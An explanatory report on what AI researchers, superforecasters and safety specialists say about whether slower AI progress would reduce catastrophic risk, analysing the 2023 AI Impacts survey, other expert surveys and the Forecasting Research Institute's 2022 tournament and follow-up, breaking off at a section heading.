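# What experts and forecasters say about slower AI progress and catastrophic risk

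## The question and the ways of asking it

Researchers have long argued over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe. A separate question is whether the same technology would be less dangerous if it arrived more slowly. Nobody can test this by experiment, because AI will develop only once. Researchers have instead collected judgments from people who build AI systems, people with a record of accurate forecasts and people who work on AI safety.

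Those judgments are easy to misread because they depend heavily on what "slower" means and on the exact question asked. For example, a scientist who would like AI to progress faster may still believe that speed is dangerous, and a forecaster who expects more deaths if progress is rapid may doubt that a law against rapid progress would save anyone.

In this report, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, unless a study defines it otherwise. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public, uses this threshold. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe but probably not an existential one, because humanity would probably recover. Artificial general intelligence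 (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people can do, though definitions differ between studies. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend.

### Why speed might matter

The most direct reason concerns safety research. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, starts from the premise that safety progress takes time. At each stage of development, somebody has to make sure that the next generation of systems will not be disastrous, and the effort fails if that generation arrives before the work is done. He adds that this holds even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, because they need time too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a risky operation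 now or wait for a more skilful surgeon. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient could die of the disease in the meantime.

Institutions also need time to adapt. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, describes rapid progress as a danger in its own right because it would disrupt employment, the economy and the balance of power within and between nations. The company also expected this disruption and the problem of building AI safely to make each other worse. Upheaval would make it harder to develop AI carefully, and a race between companies or states could push them to deploy systems that nobody has good grounds to trust.

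An AI accident that kills a few hundred people might also frighten governments into acting before a far worse one, if enough time separates the two. Forecasters gave similar reasons when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to explain their answers. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before the death toll could reach a tenth of humanity.

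All of this assumes that somebody uses the time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the objection that slowing AI would also slow alignment research, because that research may need to study the newest systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains a model in which, if computing power does not grow, a pause in which people learn nothing only adds exposure to risk.

### Three groups of futures

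A future, as the term is used here, is a complete list of the facts that bear on the outcome, except the speed of AI progress. It includes how hard alignment is, how sensibly governments behave, and who gets hold of the technology. Some futures are safe at any speed, because alignment turns out to be easy or because people handle the dangers well even in a hurry. Others end in catastrophe at any speed, because the problem is too hard to solve in whatever time people would realistically take. The time-sensitive band is the set of futures that end in catastrophe if AI progress is fast but not if it is slow.

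In 2023 Anthropic made a similar division, based on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In its intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In its pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable. These scenarios match the three groups closely but not perfectly. In an intermediate scenario, speed decides the outcome only if the necessary work could not be finished on the faster schedule, even with more money and researchers. In a pessimistic scenario, the only remedy is never to build such systems, which is a different proposal from building them later. Anthropic also pointed out that the worst cases might resemble the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so no one can simply observe which scenario is the real one.

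*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that expands on Chris Olah's remarks on how Anthropic's team sees the problem, offers another way to picture the band. It places possible worlds on a scale from very easy to impossible and treats alignment research as dealing with them progressively. The band is then the part of the scale that researchers would cover by the time powerful AI arrives if progress were slow, but not if it were fast.

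The width of the band therefore depends on the length of the delay. A delay of a month would make almost no difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to halt the most dangerous development, says that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. People who disagree about "slowing down" may simply have different lengths of delay in mind. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, regard superintelligence as almost certain doom but apparently favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. For them the band is very narrow if the delay is two years but may be wide if it is many decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more hopeful about shorter delays. According to the summary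 of his interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks that alignment is probably solvable with enough time and that the world is not on course to have that time.

Slowing AI progress prevents catastrophe only in futures where fast progress would cause one and slower progress would not. Where catastrophe would happen at any speed, slowing only delays it. There may also be futures in which slowing itself causes catastrophe, and these count against it. For example, Anna and Ben might both put the risk under fast progress at 20%. Anna thinks 18 of those 20 percentage points come from futures where catastrophe happens at any speed, so she expects slowing to remove two points of risk. Ben thinks 18 of the 20 points depend on speed, so he expects slowing to remove almost all of the risk. Carla puts the risk at only 3% but thinks all of it comes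 from haste, so she has slightly more reason than Anna to want a slowdown. An overall estimate of AI risk, which is what surveys most often collect, is therefore a poor guide to how much the person giving it thinks slowing would help.

Slower progress can also delay a catastrophe without preventing it. If it moves a catastrophe from 2045 to 2065, a forecast of catastrophes before 2050 will show lower risk even though the catastrophe still happens. This matters less when the forecast has a later end date.

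### Four things that "slower" can mean

In the simplest version of the question, every AI project slows by the same amount. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) told respondents to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Under that assumption, no company or country gains on its rivals. Carlsmith analyses a similar idealised case, in which restraint binds everyone, starts and stops for good reasons, and has almost no side effects beyond the delay. Such a slowdown is a useful thought experiment, but no existing authority could bring it about.

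Slowing down affects risk differently when one company or country does it alone. Carlsmith distinguishes a leader that "burns" its lead by spending the time on safety work from a developer that drops out of the race. The leader gains only as much time as it was ahead. The developer that drops out leaves the danger from everyone else roughly unchanged, unless it shares its safety research. He illustrates this with made-up numbers for two rival countries, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. With these numbers, your country raises the risk by ten percentage points if it slows alone, but the risk falls by forty points if both slow. Someone can therefore oppose a national pause and support an international one while holding the same view of how dangerous AI is.

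AGI might also arrive later because it proves hard to build. Current methods could stall or the money could run out, without anyone choosing to slow down. Bostrom treats the time until AGI becomes available as largely a product of technical difficulty and competitive investment, and so hard for anyone to change much. He distinguishes this from any pause that people choose once AGI exists. The reason for a delay also matters for safety, because if current methods stall and AGI eventually comes from a different design, some of the safety research done in the meantime may concern the wrong kind of system.

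The last meaning concerns only the final stretch, from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, recommends slowing this part. In its scenario *AI 2040*, written as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading development that would otherwise take one year over many years, perhaps a decade.

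Bostrom argues that extra time might be worth more between building AGI and releasing it at scale than it is now. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to study its forerunners and guess which findings will carry over, but afterwards they can test it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work. He therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. For many of the cases he models, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before releasing it at scale. A person who accepts this advice wants AI to go faster and then slower, and has no good way to answer a survey that offers one speed for the whole period.

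### Three kinds of question

A preference question asks how fast the respondent would like AI progress to be. A survey might ask, for example, "Over the next ten years, would you rather see AI progress faster than today, slower, or at the same pace?" The answer depends on beliefs about catastrophe and on everything else the respondent cares about, such as cures, jobs, national power and how interesting the work is. These other concerns can outweigh even an enormous risk. Bostrom imagines that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by ending the diseases of ageing. Someone who cared only about the expected lifespan of those people would then favour launching it immediately over never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. Few people care only about that, and Bostrom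 deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. But the example shows that wanting faster progress is weak evidence that someone thinks AI is safe.

In a conditional forecast, respondents estimate a probability on the assumption that something else is true. For example, a researcher might ask, "Suppose that by 2035 AI can do nearly all office work. How likely is a catastrophe by 2100? Now suppose that by 2035 it can do only a fifth of that work. How likely is a catastrophe by 2100?" The forecasting website Metaculus publishes questions of this kind. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* calls the condition the "parent" question and the outcome the "child" question. Forecasters estimate the child twice, once for each answer to the parent. The method leaves out what respondents want to happen and shows how they think the two events are connected.

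The difference between the two answers is not necessarily the effect of slowing. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight explains why in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. (Futarchy is a proposal to choose policies using betting markets.) People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, and Dynomight reads the randomised trials as showing that vitamin D itself does little. The probability of A given that one observes B, P(A|B), differs from the probability of A given that somebody brings B about, P(A|do(B)). The same problem affects forecasts of nuclear war if an American president imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The forecaster will consider clashes between aircraft, but also what the order would reveal about the president's mood and what he might do next.

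The same confusion can affect forecasts about AI progress. A forecaster asked to assume slow progress by 2035 has to imagine a cause. The methods might have hit a limit, a war might have destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, or the great powers might have been getting on unusually well and agreed to be careful. War makes a catastrophe more likely whatever happens to AI, and good relations make one less likely, so the difference between the two forecasts may overstate or understate the effect of slower progress itself. Dynomight still thinks conditional forecasts have some value, and recommends treating them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to weigh sceptically.

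To measure a policy's effect, a question has to ask about that effect directly: "If the United States and China signed a treaty next year that capped the computing power used to train any AI system, how much would the treaty itself raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2100?" The respondent must keep the rest of the world as it is and trace the treaty's consequences, including cheating and evasion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* page lists "conditional policy forecasts" among the organisation's tools. A question that asks only how likely a catastrophe is *given* that the treaty exists is an ordinary conditional forecast. Its answer also reflects the conditions that led to the treaty, because governments that sign one are probably already alarmed or already on good terms. The two approaches would yield the same probability of catastrophe only if a lottery decided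 whether the treaty took effect, because its existence would then be unrelated to those conditions.

One person can answer the three kinds of question in different directions without contradiction. A hypothetical machine-learning researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 6% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. She forecasts that signing a treaty would raise the risk by one percentage point, because she expects it to drive the work into secret military laboratories. Yet she would like somewhat faster progress, because she expects AI to cure diseases that kill tens of millions of people a year and thinks that is worth the risk. Her colleague puts the risk at 1% at either speed, but he would prefer slower progress to protect people whose jobs are at stake. He thinks a treaty would reduce the risk a little because its inspectors would catch misuse. A preference survey would record that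 she favors faster progress and he favors slower progress, although only she thinks rapid progress is more dangerous.

### Who has answered

Published AI researchers have papers in the leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed them, caution that they are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, puts skilled forecasters on panels alongside subject experts. Safety specialists work on alignment or on the wider risks of AI. They have usually thought about the question longest, though many chose the field because they were already worried about the danger. Security officials, serving or retired, come from defence, intelligence and diplomacy,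 and their experience is most relevant to whether rival states would keep an agreement to slow down.

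## Surveys that ask which speed of progress people prefer

In October 2023 a team led by Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers how fast they would like AI to progress. The answers split almost evenly between faster and slower. In the same survey, the typical researcher put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more. The team did not ask how that chance would change with the speed of progress, so the survey cannot show how strongly researchers think the two are connected.

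### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues published their full account in a journal in October 2025, but the findings are older than that date suggests. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%.

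The team offered each person $50 or an equivalent reward, after a pilot in which paid invitations drew substantially more responses than unpaid ones. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded, so the team used public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to check how the two groups differed. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. These gaps seem to have had little effect on the risk estimates, since academics and industry researchers gave the same median chance of extinction.

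The extinction figures made headlines and drew criticism, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One common worry was that people already afraid of AI were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to respond, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole group. She adds that a larger survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%.

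All these checks concern beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive and how well it will turn out, but the team published no similar check for preferred speed. If industry researchers favor faster progress more than academics do, for instance, the survey understates support for it. However, the group with a special interest in the subject is too small to have produced the overall split. Even if all of that 10.3% had wanted slower progress, about 27% of the remaining respondents would have wanted it too.

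### The speed question

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked "What rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future?" and told them to "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers put this question to a random subset of about a quarter of the respondents. The survey reports 675 responses, and the percentages exclude 29 people who answered "other".

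| Preferred speed | Approximate number of people | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster | 105 | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 154 | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 182 | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 202 | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 32 | 4.8% |

In total, 38% wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower. With this many answers, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so neither side has a clear lead. Four out of five respondents chose one of the three middle options. More than three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower", but the most popular single answer was "somewhat slower".

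Respondents who followed the instruction about "all projects" could not have chosen "faster" merely to put their own country or company ahead. The 38% figure is therefore better evidence of support for AI progress itself than answers to a question about national policy would be. Likewise, the 35% who preferred slower progress did not endorse a slowdown by one country or company alone.

The wording also leaves unclear whether "all projects" includes safety research. A respondent who assumed that safety work would slow down along with everything else would see little to gain from a slower pace. The question gives no reason for the change in speed either, so the causes that respondents imagined could affect their answers, as they can in conditional forecasts. Respondents also had to judge the baseline speed for themselves, with no indication of whether "somewhat slower" means a tenth slower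 or half as fast.

### The same researchers on extinction

Almost everyone in the survey gave at least two probabilities for an outcome like human extinction. For the general question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, assigned at random.

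| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence turns out extremely badly in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

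These outcomes are close to an existential catastrophe. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Grace and colleagues report that one in ten respondents to the general question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance.

The figures are rough. Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the median estimate was 10% for the first and 5% for the second. Different people answered the two questions, so this doesn't mean that any respondent was inconsistent, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat either figure as precise.

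On the general question, 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The mean probability was 23% for an extremely good outcome and 9% for an extremely bad one. Still, 48% of the optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts said when it announced the results that high hopes and dire concerns usually occur together.

Respondents were much less divided on safety research than on speed. The team defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, beyond what improvements in capability already achieve. Of 1,329 people asked how much society should prioritise it, 34% said "much more" than at present, 36% said "more", and only 8% wanted less. The combined 70% who wanted more was close to the 68% in 2022 and well above the 49% in 2016.

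That is twice the share who wanted slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress also wanted more safety research, about 35% of researchers wanted only the research. They apparently think the way to make AI safer is to put more people and money into the problem. But the comparison is not quite fair, because slower progress has an obvious downside, and few people oppose more safety research when the question doesn't ask them to give anything up for it.

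### Did the worried researchers want to slow down?

The published paper does not break down preferred speed by risk estimate, though its appendix compares risk estimates by seniority, region, type of employer and amount of previous thought. Anyone could calculate the breakdown from the public, anonymised answers, because nearly everyone who answered the speed question also gave a probability for an extremely bad outcome.

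About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction, at least a 5% chance, and 35% wanted slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in that 58%, about 23% of all respondents would have seen at least a 5% chance of such an outcome and still not wanted AI to slow down.

The totals are less informative about people who wanted AI to speed up. The worried 58% and the 38% who preferred faster progress add up to 96%, so the two groups might not overlap at all. If people's risk estimates had no bearing on their preferred speed, about 22% of respondents would belong to both. The true overlap is probably between zero and 22%, because fear of extinction presumably makes people less keen on speed. It would be surprising if it were close to zero, given how often the same person expressed both hope and fear. But the claim that many researchers see a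 real chance of extinction and still want faster progress is an inference from the totals and should not be reported as a finding of the survey.

### Why someone might accept the risk and want more speed

Wanting faster progress while fearing extinction is not necessarily a contradiction, although the commentator thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, described the 2023 results as full of contradictions. The speed question is about optimism, which depends on good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose a respondent thinks that AI has a 10% chance of turning out extremely well and a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly at the current speed, and that faster progress would change these to 16% and 6%. She could reasonably feel more optimistic about faster progress, even though she thinks it would raise the risk of extinction by a fifth.

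Other respondents may have thought that little of the risk depends on the pace of progress, so slower progress would mainly postpone the benefits. They could have high risk estimates and still have no reason to prefer a slower pace.

The time frame also matters, because the speed question covered the five years from late 2023 to late 2028 and respondents mostly expected the most powerful systems much later. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, though the 50% date was 2116 for a differently worded question about the automation of all jobs. Someone who expected the danger to arrive in the 2040s might have associated faster progress before 2028 with better medicine and more useful software. But five years of faster progress would also bring the dangerous systems closer, which the question did not prompt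 respondents to consider.

Many respondents also doubted that safety work was especially urgent. The team showed some of them a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of these respondents, 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, while 30% thought it less valuable. Researchers who believe that the useful safety work will come later have little reason to want slower progress now.

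People who chose "slower" may not have been thinking of extinction either. The team asked 1,345 respondents how concerned they were about eleven scenarios over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, drew substantial or extreme concern from 86%, the highest share for any scenario, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations drew the same level of concern from 73%, and AI making economic inequality worse from 71%. Any of these could make slower progress look better for humanity's future, even to someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero. Answers on both sides of the speed question may therefore reflect other concerns, so they don't show how many researchers think slowing down would prevent a catastrophe.

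### Speed as a response to risk

Another survey from the same month asked about speed more directly as a response to risk. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters in the United States. Participants first rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from advanced AI over the next decade or two, ranging from biased hiring tools to human extinction. They then answered the question "In your opinion, what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" by choosing to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

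This question is about policy, and it presents changing the speed of progress as a remedy for risk. It also follows 18 descriptions of things going wrong, which could push people towards caution. Unlike Grace's team, the researchers did not ask participants to assume that all projects would be affected equally. An expert might have opposed slowing down because they took "we" to mean the United States and worried that China would carry on.

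The voters were more inclined than the experts to slow AI progress rather than maintain or accelerate it, and the difference was much too large to be due to chance. The voters also rated the risks as more likely, including the existential risks, and more damaging. This is what one would expect if fear of AI leads people to favour slowing it.

But the two groups differ in many other ways. The experts build AI for a living and came from all over the world. Their average age was 32, compared with 44 for the voters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether experts underestimate the risks, perhaps because they have incentives to play down harms they may be causing, or whether voters overestimate them because subjects like terrorism are vivid and frightening. Comparing participants within each group would be more informative, and the anonymised data should allow this because each participant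 both rated the risks and chose a speed.

The expert sample deserves less trust than the one in Grace's survey. The researchers emailed 8,000 authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, offering the same $50 reward, and 120 (1.5%) took part. The email's subject line was "Survey on Societal-Scale AI Risks", so recipients knew the topic before deciding whether to take part. The researchers acknowledge that especially concerned or especially unconcerned experts may have been more likely to respond. The voter sample was small for a national poll, but the team weighted it by age, education, party, past vote and other characteristics to resemble the electorate.

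### Asking when to build AGI

Surveys can also ask about building AGI rather than about the pace of progress. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked respondents which statement best described their position "on when we should build AGI". "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The choices, as listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), were never, "Eventually, but not soon", "Soon, but not as fast as possible", and developing more powerful and general systems as fast as possible.

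These options separate people whom the 2023 survey grouped together. A researcher who thinks AGI should never exist and one who would like it in 30 years disagree about whether extra time can make AGI acceptable, but both might have told Grace's team that they wanted slower progress. Field's question doesn't give a reference speed, however, so someone who chooses "Soon, but not as fast as possible" might want AI to progress more slowly than it does today, or might think the current pace is already well below the maximum.

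Field also found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This affects how much weight their preferences should carry, because a multiple-choice answer doesn't show whether a researcher who wants faster progress has considered and rejected the arguments about alignment or has never come across them.

### How old the answers are

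The 2023 answers describe what researchers wanted less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and much of the five-year period in the question has already passed. "Current speed" meant the pace of October 2023, so a person who was content with that pace could think today's far too fast without having changed their mind.

Opinions in the field can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier, moving from 2060 to 2047. In the previous six years, it had moved by one year. It is unclear whether preferences about speed have changed as much, because Grace and colleagues report answers to that question only for 2023. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon".

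*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The concern is partly about speed, since AI systems that improve AI could sharply accelerate progress.

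In 2023, Grace's team asked 299 researchers about a similar argument, that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought it unlikely. The two results do not show a change of opinion, because the survey question was about how likely the acceleration is, while the interview result is about how dangerous it would be, and the 25 prominent interviewees are not a random sample. The interviewees also disagreed about timelines and how to govern the risk, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies.

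## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its follow-up studies

Probability estimates show more clearly than preferences about the speed of AI how much danger people think speed creates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected thousands of these estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers never asked how risky AI would be if progress were slower. The closest they came was in a survey after the tournament, when they asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. In two smaller follow-up studies, the institute's researchers also asked about pauses, regulation and falling investment.

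### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some experts worked on AI and others on different dangers, such as engineered diseases. The 59 questions covered many subjects besides AI.

Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them with a team and revised them. Each team also wrote a rationale, a summary of its members' main arguments on both sides of a question. The organisers gave prizes for good rationales to encourage people to share arguments that would improve others' forecasts.

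Forecasters discussed the speed of AI progress in several of these rationales. Some argued that if AI went quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, people would struggle to stay in control and would have only a few chances to get alignment right. Others thought that current methods would stall and that AGI would need new breakthroughs. However, none of the tournament forecasts isolates the effect of speed. Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

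### Rewarding forecasts about the year 2100

Forecasting contests normally reward people once the outcome is known, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. For questions that resolve after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The organisers scored the predictions about others by how close they came, which they could check straight away.

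The idea is that if everyone in a group is well informed and thinking hard, the evidence is a good guide to what the group will say. Someone who finds a strong argument that AI is dangerous should expect others to find it too, and so predict a higher group forecast. But the method also rewards people for knowing a group's shared opinions, even if those opinions are wrong. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction but knows that most superforecasters will say less than 1%. She gets the best score by predicting less than 1% for them. She can still report 20% as her own view, but its accuracy doesn't affect her score.

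Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may already have known one another's views.

People with high reciprocal scores also tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the best-scoring fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. If reciprocal scores indicate accuracy about the distant future, the lower figure deserves more weight. Some evidence links these scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds for forecasts decades ahead.

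### The main forecasts of AI risk

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. For a catastrophe, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

Both groups therefore thought a catastrophe was about four to six times as likely as extinction. Many teams pointed out how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people on remote islands and uncontacted tribes. Most of the catastrophes participants had in mind would leave many survivors. The survey after the tournament covered only extinction, so it provides no evidence about how the timing of AGI affects these other catastrophes.

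### Extinction risk if AGI arrives by 2070

In the survey, AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or that AI had transformed the world to a similar degree. The organisers also asked about "transformative AI", which they defined as AI that raises the world's total output to more than 15% above its previous peak in at least one year.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters (78 people) | AI experts |
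|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, with no assumption about when AGI arrives | 0.225% | 2% (21 people) |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% (23 people) |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% (23 people) |
| Extinction by 2100 if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% (23 people) |
| Extinction by 2200 if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% (23 people) |

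The unconditional figures come from the tournament but include only people who also answered the survey, so they are lower than the main results of 0.38% and 3%. When forecasters assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose more than fourfold and the experts' tripled. When they assumed transformative AI, the superforecasters' median rose just as much, but the experts' rose only from 2% to 3%.

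The table compares the risk if AGI arrives by 2070 with the risk across all possible futures, including those in which nobody builds AGI this century. The higher estimate for the first therefore doesn't show that an earlier AGI would be more dangerous than a later one. A forecaster who thinks AGI carries the same risk whenever it arrives, and that weaker AI carries none, would also raise her estimate on learning that AGI will exist by 2070, because that rules out the futures without AGI. Her answers would fit the pattern in the table even though she thinks delay makes AGI no safer.

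A rough calculation can compare futures in which AGI arrives by 2070 with those in which it doesn't. The median superforecaster in the survey gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by then. If the risk of extinction by 2100 is 1% in those futures, they contribute 0.13 percentage points to the overall 0.225%. The other 87% of futures contribute the remaining 0.095 points, so their average risk is about 0.11%. Extinction by 2100 would then be about nine times as likely if AGI arrives by 2070 as if it doesn't. The comparison is still imperfect because the 87% includes futures with AGI in 2075, AGI in 2300 and no AGI at all.

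The calculation also treats medians from separate questions as if they were one person's beliefs, which can produce badly wrong results. The experts' medians of 6% and 2% are consistent only if AGI has at most a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2070. If the chance were higher, the risk from futures with AGI by 2070 would alone exceed 2%.

The two questions also defined the outcome differently. In the tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. In the survey, they estimated the chance of "human extinction" given AGI, with no definition and no requirement that AI be the cause. The conditional figures would be too high for this comparison if participants took the question literally and included extinction from pandemics and nuclear war, and too low if they left out cases with a few thousand survivors. The superforecasters'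 numbers are so small that if other causes added half a percentage point to their survey answer, that would explain about two-thirds of the increase.

The superforecasters' median forecast of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, which puts about two-thirds of the risk after 2100. For the experts, it was only about a seventh. If the danger lasts that long, delaying AGI would push some of it past 2100 without removing it. For example, if extinction has a 1% chance of happening in the first 30 years after AGI and a 3% chance over the first 130, whenever AGI arrives, then moving AGI from 2070 to 2090 would leave only ten years of danger before 2100. The forecast for 2100 might fall from 1% to about 0.3%, but humanity would face the same risk 20 years later. The results do not include a forecast for 2200 with later AGI, so it is unclear how much of the risk a delay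 would postpone and how much it would avoid.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

After the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. The institute then organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, but the forecasts are from 2023.

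The researchers recruited 22 people for their opposing views. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put AI extinction risk below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to give a risk above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls, most of them with a moderator.

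The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In July 2023, after the collaboration had ended, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of the tournament's participants had not really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. But unfamiliar arguments don't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well by the end of the collaboration.

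Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern had made it more likely that people would coordinate to slow or stop research on AI capabilities. This person evidently believed that slowing down would help. That is only one person's view, but it addresses the effect of slower progress more directly than any of the tournament's numbers do.

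### When the two sides expected powerful AI

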